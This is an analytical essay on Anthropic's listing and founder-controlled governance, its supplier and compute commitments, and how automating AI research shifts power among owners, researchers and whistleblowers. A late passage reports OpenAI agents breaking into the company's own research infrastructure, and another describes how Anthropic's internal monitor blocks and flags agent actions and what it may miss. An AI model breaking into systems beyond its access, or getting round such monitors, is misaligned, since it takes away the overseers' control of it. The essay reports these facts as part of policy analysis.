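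Israel seems to be right about the trustees acting alone, and Hadfield seems to be right about a board that turned against its chief executive. Such a board would also have to retain Anthropic's staff. They own so much stock that, if dismissing the chief executive hurt the share price, it could anger them as much as Altman's dismissal angered OpenAI's staff.

### Could shareholders overrule the trust?

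A large enough majority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the lawyers who helped design it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

This worried some outsiders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described the shareholders' power as a kill switch. The article covered a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but concluded that neither company had resolved the tension between its mission and its investors.

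If the same rule still applies and counts votes in the ordinary way, the listing made this power much harder for outside investors to use. They have less than 39% of the votes, so they couldn't form a large majority without the founders. The founders already have most of the votes they would need. If changing the trust took 75%, for example, they would need only another 14 points. The trust would then protect the mission better against investors than against founders who had changed their minds.

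Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to show why this could matter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, they would have had trouble justifying a refusal to shareholders because he was offering so much money. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to turn down such an offer.

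The law lets directors refuse, but hardly anyone can force them to. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and in a listed company they need at least $2 million worth of shares or 2% of the total. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic is endangering humanity can't bring that case. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes expensive. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so they offer little precedent.

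### When the founders leave

The Class F share lasts until fewer than three of the seven founders have been members of Founder LLC for 90 days. If founders leave, the same 50.1% will belong to fewer people. With three members left, any two could direct it.

Once the share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size and hold elections for one group a year. Companies used this arrangement in the 1980s to slow hostile bidders, who could otherwise replace a whole board at one meeting. The trust's share has no expiry date, so a bidder who bought every Class A share would still face directors it hadn't elected.

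The prospectus also covers the possibility of someone with no commitment to the mission getting hold of the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules, but as long as the share kept its usual powers, its new owner would help choose the directors who interpret those rules.

### Specialists who became owners

At least five of the founders became known for research or engineering. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research and wrote most of its charter. Brown led the engineering of GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known early language model, according to iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, McCandlish is its chief architect, and Olah leads its research on how models work internally. If those five agreed, they could direct the Class F share with one more vote than they need.

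Unlike Veblen's engineers and Galbraith's specialists, these researchers have influence that doesn't depend on their being hard to replace. Olah has a vote in Founder LLC whether or not anyone else can do his research.

Not everyone who did early technical work at Anthropic got such a vote. Benjamin Mann has worked there since January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, is often called a co-founder. But he isn't a member of Founder LLC, so he has no part in its 50.1% vote.

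Ownership also gives researchers more to lose. At the listing price, each founder's remaining shares were worth about $20 billion, and each sold a further $280 million worth. Their pledge would still leave them with about $4 billion each. A founder who wants to slow down AI development has a far better chance of succeeding than an employee who signs a letter, but also has much more money at stake if the company falls behind.

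### Founders' votes at other developers

Founders also control several of Anthropic's competitors.

| Company | Who can outvote everyone else | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg alone | Shares with ten votes each |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Shares with ten votes each |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk alone | Shares with extra votes |
| Anthropic | Any four of the seven founders, except when the trust elects directors | One share with 50.1% of the votes |

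At Meta and Alphabet, a founder who sells a ten-vote share normally gives up the extra votes, because the buyer gets a share with only one vote. The founders would therefore lose control if they sold most of their shares. With Anthropic's Class F share, the founders' control depends very little on how many shares they keep. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

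A founder of Anthropic has to persuade three others before using the controlling vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Musk's concentrated power at SpaceX. It also describes how Meta resisted shareholders who wanted annual meetings to discuss children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about their safety. Seven founders may be more likely to notice such a mistake than one.

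They may not be much more likely, though. All seven worked at OpenAI, two are siblings, and they have stayed together since 2021, so they can easily make the same mistake.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google each own more than 5% of Anthropic, according to iefimerida. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each stake would be worth more than $75 billion. Both companies also rent computers to Anthropic, sell its models to their customers, and compete with it.

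Investment and purchases often come in the same deal. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the same partnership.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined earlier deals of this kind in a staff report in January 2025. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that, besides shares, the cloud companies had received rights to be consulted, some control or exclusivity, and part of the developer's revenue, depending on the deal. Developers had to spend much of the investment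 on the investor's cloud services.

The FTC's staff worried that such deals could make it expensive for a developer to change supplier and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors couldn't get. They also thought other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers. The report didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two months earlier, Britain's competition authority had decided that Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic's policies through their partnership.

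Those judgements came before Anthropic made most of its current commitments. In a September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six suppliers over a decade. It couldn't avoid paying about 80% of this, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The table lists the five largest.

| Supplier | Expected spending | Can it be cancelled? |
|---|---|---|
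| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion by 2033 | No, Anthropic pays even for computing it doesn't use |
| Amazon | $110 billion by 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| SpaceX, through xAI | Up to $84.5 billion by 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

The sixth supplier, AMD, expected to provide more than $20 billion of computing capacity and had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares.

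By October the SpaceX agreements had risen to as much as $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that an updated prospectus put all data centre commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045.

### Can Anthropic afford it?

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the equipment. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

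Anthropic has some time to close the gap. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With nearly all of the $81.3 billion from the listing, it could pay at that rate for about two years without any revenue. Its revenue also grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. But if growth stops before the largest bills come due, the company will struggle to pay them.

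Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, though none accounts for more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Losing one would hurt the company, but no single customer can do nearly as much damage as a major supplier.

### Which decisions could suppliers or bills force?

Suppliers have probably already affected where Anthropic gets its computing power. Anthropic said in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and wouldn't supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic has agreed to spend $86 billion renting Nvidia chips through smaller cloud companies, and it is leasing equipment for data centres that other companies will run for it. The explanation for the shortfall is Anthropic's own.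 The three companies also need chips for their own products, so they might have held some back even from a customer they didn't compete with.

Financing can also affect which chips Anthropic uses. Some funding from Google and AMD depends on Anthropic leasing or installing their equipment. Anthropic says the money from its listing could give it more freedom to choose its chips. It has built software that moves work between four companies' chips, which makes each supplier somewhat easier to replace.

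The need for revenue is most likely to affect model releases. If Anthropic withheld a finished model for three months because it thought the model too dangerous to sell, its computing bill for those months would still be about $26 billion, by Tom's Hardware's estimate.

Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom adds a penalty for missing revenue conditions. Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. If Anthropic misses the conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, adding about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. The notes could then also turn into shares at 85% of the market price, so $42 billion of debt would become about $49 billion worth of shares.

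Those shares would be 2.5% of the company at a valuation of $2 trillion, but at $200 billion they would be nearly a quarter of its earlier value, and existing shareholders would lose a great deal. Even then, Broadcom couldn't take control, because new shares don't reduce the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic would still decide how cautious to be, though the contract makes caution more expensive.

Anthropic might find it easier to afford a pause in training than to withhold a finished model. In the first half of 2026 it used less than a third of its computing budget to serve customers, and most of the rest went to research, training and use by its own staff. Customers wanted more computing power than it could provide, so if Anthropic stopped training for a few months, it could use some of those machines to sell more of its existing models. It would lose revenue later if rivals released better models.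 Its expenses are therefore a weak reason to refuse a short pause, though they are a serious obstacle to a long one that competitors don't join.

A supplier could in theory cut Anthropic off. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it would suffer if a supplier reduced the computing power it provides, raised the price or ended the agreement. But Amazon and Google have strong reasons to keep Anthropic in business, because cutting it off would damage their own investments and lose them contracts worth about $110 billion each. They could still bargain harder over a renewal.

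Broadcom has similar reasons. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment, which a new company will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom has to pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. Its liability could reach about $43 billion, so it would lose a lot of money by driving Anthropic into default.

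SpaceX is the supplier that could most easily stop selling computing power to Anthropic. It competes with Anthropic through xAI, and most of the agreements in the September draft could be cancelled with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX as well as Anthropic can give that notice, Musk could end those agreements without anyone else's approval. SpaceX would lose a very large customer, but Anthropic would have three months to replace the computing power, and its larger suppliers already won't sell it everything it wants.

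## AI systems that take over research work

Anthropic's founders would keep their controlling votes even if nobody needed their research any more, but most researchers at frontier developers have no such votes. Their influence depends on being hard to replace. Part of their job is now research automation, using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

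### What a substitute does to the split

Suppose an owner of compute and a researcher can together make a model worth 12, but neither can make anything of value alone. The Shapley value gives each of them 6, because whoever joins second adds the whole 12, and each is second in one of the two possible orders.

Now suppose the owner also has an AI system that can make a model worth 9 without the researcher. If the owner arrives first, she makes a model worth 9 and the researcher then adds 3. If the researcher arrives first, he makes nothing and the owner then adds 12. On average the owner gets (9 + 12)/2 = 10.5 and the researcher gets (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. His share has dropped from half to an eighth, although he is as skilled as before and the model they make together is worth the same.

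Researchers gain much less from bargaining together when they compete with a machine than when they compete only with each other. In the earlier example, two interchangeable researchers raised their joint share from 4 to 6 by bargaining together, because the owner then had nobody else. If the owner has a machine that can make 9, they can raise their joint share only from 1 to 1.5.

The developer may also have to share her gain if the model needs a separate compute supplier. When the developer, the supplier and the researcher can't make anything without one another, each gets 4. Once the developer and the supplier can make 9 without the researcher, they get 5.5 each and he gets 1.

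Automation could still leave some researchers better off. Suppose the owner can make 20 with AI systems alone, but 40 if someone with good judgement directs them. That person gets half of the difference, or 10, which is more than the original 6 but only a quarter of the total. If two people could direct the systems equally well, each would get only 3.3.

Applying this to a real developer requires knowing how much it would lose if its staff left and its AI systems stayed. No developer publishes that figure, only rough substitutes for it.

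### How much of the work AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, Claude can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives Claude a general instruction and supervises while it does most of the work. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

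Anthropic had its own models produce these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model could easily underestimate what people decided in conversation and never wrote down. The figure also came out two months before Anthropic sold shares to investors, who had reason to welcome it. More importantly, a person still supervises the work that Claude "leads". If that person's corrections make the results usable, Anthropic would lose far more without them than the 26% figure implies.

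OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes, which may have been the harder ones.

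OpenAI also reported that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of what its agents wrote. That fits its statement that people still set research priorities, but it's weak evidence for it, because a plan can be much shorter than the code that implements it.

Most of the newer figures are measures of volume. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, takes several from Anthropic's amended prospectus, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports others from Anthropic's published study of its own workforce.

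| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 90% in September 2026 | Who decided what to write and who checked it |
| Daily code per Anthropic engineer | More than 45 times the 2024 average | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Anthropic's own use of Claude, at customer prices | First exceeded monthly staff costs in April 2026 | Employees' shares, and the lower cost to Anthropic of running its own model |
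| Hours agents worked per human hour, Anthropic research | 19 in August 2026 | How much human work an agent does in an hour |
| The same ratio in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | The same |

As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. To isolate the effect of agents, the workforce study compared 192 Anthropic engineers who had adopted them with 74 who hadn't yet. The adopters' code output rose sharply, but keen, productive engineers may have adopted agents first, and the comparison still measures the quantity of code.

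Developers can also have a reason to make automation look limited. In a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of the tests that might have settled this were already too easy for the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions.

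*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that are more relevant to the bargaining account. These include how researchers divide their time and the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things like computers instead of people. Together with data on hiring and pay, these measures could help test three competing predictions about who gains influence as automation proceeds.

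### Influence for whoever owns the machines

Some people expect influence to pass to whoever controls the compute and the AI systems that run on it. A chief executive who now has to persuade hundreds of researchers would only have to instruct AI agents. Even an executive who valued the researchers' objections might replace the researchers with agents, because rivals that had already done so would have lower costs and perhaps work faster.

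AI systems that take over research work would strengthen formal control, whatever its holders want to do with it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but reinstated him after the staff threatened to leave. If agents could have done most of the staff's work, the directors could probably have kept him out and carried on. A government would also find it easier to take over a developer if it didn't need the cooperation of thousands of employees.

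If AI systems were taking over research work, developers would employ fewer researchers, or pay them less, while producing as much as before. The share of income going to capital would rise, and a wave of resignations would hardly delay the next model.

Spending on machines has grown. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million over the same number of days. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But Anthropic would need far more compute to serve its customers even if people did all the research, and revenue per employee can rise simply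 because a product sells well.

Staffing figures don't yet show owners doing without researchers. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, the company tripled in size in a year. The technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56% over about the same period, but the number of technical employees still grew to roughly 2.75 times what it had been. Pay offers to leading researchers also remain very large.

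Junior staff are the exception. Their share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, according to the workforce study, which two Anthropic economists wrote with two outside researchers. In an April survey, roughly one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire less. Anthropic's success may explain some of the fall, since its valuable shares can attract experienced people. If technical hiring also tripled, Anthropic was still recruiting about as many juniors as before.

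A junior engineer whom Anthropic never hires can't resign, sign a petition or join a strike. Existing staff may not notice the loss of bargaining power until few colleagues are left to organise. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment* quotes the study on a similar point about the law: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

### Influence for the people who direct the machines

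Others expect the few people who direct AI systems to become more valuable. A researcher directing 19 agents can waste a lot of computing power by choosing a bad experiment, or make all the agents more productive by choosing a good one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans still set the direction.

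If this is right, pay should rise fastest for those who choose what the agents work on, and developers should compete more for proven judgement than for specialised technical skill. Their hiring has started to shift this way. Anthropic's managers now give more weight to applicants' autonomy and judgement and less to specific skills that AI can supply. They mentioned a record of using AI tools in about 5% of their assessments of technical candidates in 2024, and that share had tripled by 2026.

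High pay is less helpful evidence here. Meta made its largest reported offers in summer 2025, before Claude "led" even 1% of Anthropic's research, so competition between developers can explain them without automation. It would help to know whether the pay gap between top researchers and the rest has grown since then, but no developer has published enough about pay to show this.

Even 100 people doing the work of 10,000 might have little bargaining power if thousands of others could replace them. That depends on how rare the skill of directing agents turns out to be. One of Anthropic's sales representatives used AI to build a custom dashboard and sales pipeline in three or four hours, which would once have required an engineer. If directing research agents becomes similarly easy, the people who do it will be easy to replace. But judgement about research usually comes from years of doing it.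 By hiring fewer juniors, developers may be making today's senior researchers harder to replace, unless AI systems acquire the same judgement first.

### People as the bottleneck

The third prediction is that human work will limit AI research for years, so researchers as a group will keep their bargaining power. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If the 26% of work that Claude "leads" took 26% of the time, which Anthropic hasn't claimed, and Claude did it instantly, research would still take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instantly did the work that took 90% of the time, research would go ten times as fast, and people would be doing all of the work that still took time.

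Developers in this position would keep hiring many kinds of technical staff, agents would spend a lot of time waiting for people, and the need for human intervention would fall slowly. Much of the current evidence fits this pattern. Technical staff numbers are still growing. Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

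The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent in an interactive session is supposed to wait for a person, who may be busy with five other sessions. Developers also have good reason to remove whatever slows them down most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test, and that fifteen months later they did so well that the test was no longer useful.

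AI companies may still need people to supervise AI systems after those systems match human researchers in skill. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It brought the service back with tight restrictions, and its staff had to rearrange their work to fit them. In the bargaining example, the owner can't really make 9 without the researcher if it isn't safe to leave her AI system unsupervised.

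For now, the evidence best fits the view that people are still the bottleneck in AI research, although junior staff already seem to be losing influence. But that evidence covers less than two years, mostly at one company. Claude also went from leading almost none of the measured work to leading a quarter of it in six months. With change that fast, predictions about who will be hard to replace in 2028 deserve little confidence.

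### Refusing and reporting

Researchers who become easy to replace will probably lose bargaining power over pay. Their power to refuse work also depends on being hard to replace. If an engineer won't build a tool for monitoring citizens, the company now has to find a colleague who will, and the dispute may spread to other staff. With an AI agent, the company might have the tool that same afternoon. AI developers can train models to refuse certain requests, but then the developer decides which ones.

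Reporting, by contrast, depends on what people see and whether anyone believes them. Jacob Coxon wasn't indispensable to Anthropic, yet his resignation post reached a very large audience. A badly paid assistant who reads a revealing document can be a better witness than a star researcher. And a developer could pay ten people a fortune to direct AI systems and have only those ten witnesses, each with a lot of money to lose by speaking.

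A dangerous decision is much more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 100 people know and 18% if ten do. In practice people influence one another, and the chance may be even lower than 18% if management chose the ten for their loyalty.

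Employees may also be learning less about each other's work. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that many now take questions to Claude first, and one employee said that junior colleagues came to them less often. At OpenAI, several research support teams had fewer visitors at their office hours in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Asking an AI saves time, but staff probably learn about problems outside their own projects partly by talking to colleagues.

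AI systems can do some of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These systems look for agents that misbehave, so they might not flag an agent that carried out a reckless order from an executive. Even if they did, the alert would go to the company, whereas an employee can go to a regulator or a newspaper.

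Laws can protect researchers' ability to report dangers better than their bargaining power. They can shield employees who disclose dangers, and they could require developers to let outside evaluators, perhaps using their own AI systems, inspect research that few employees see. Neither measure would preserve researchers' bargaining power, which depends on the company needing their work. Whistleblower protection can't expose a project that no employee knows about, so outside access becomes more important as developers assign fewer people to each project.
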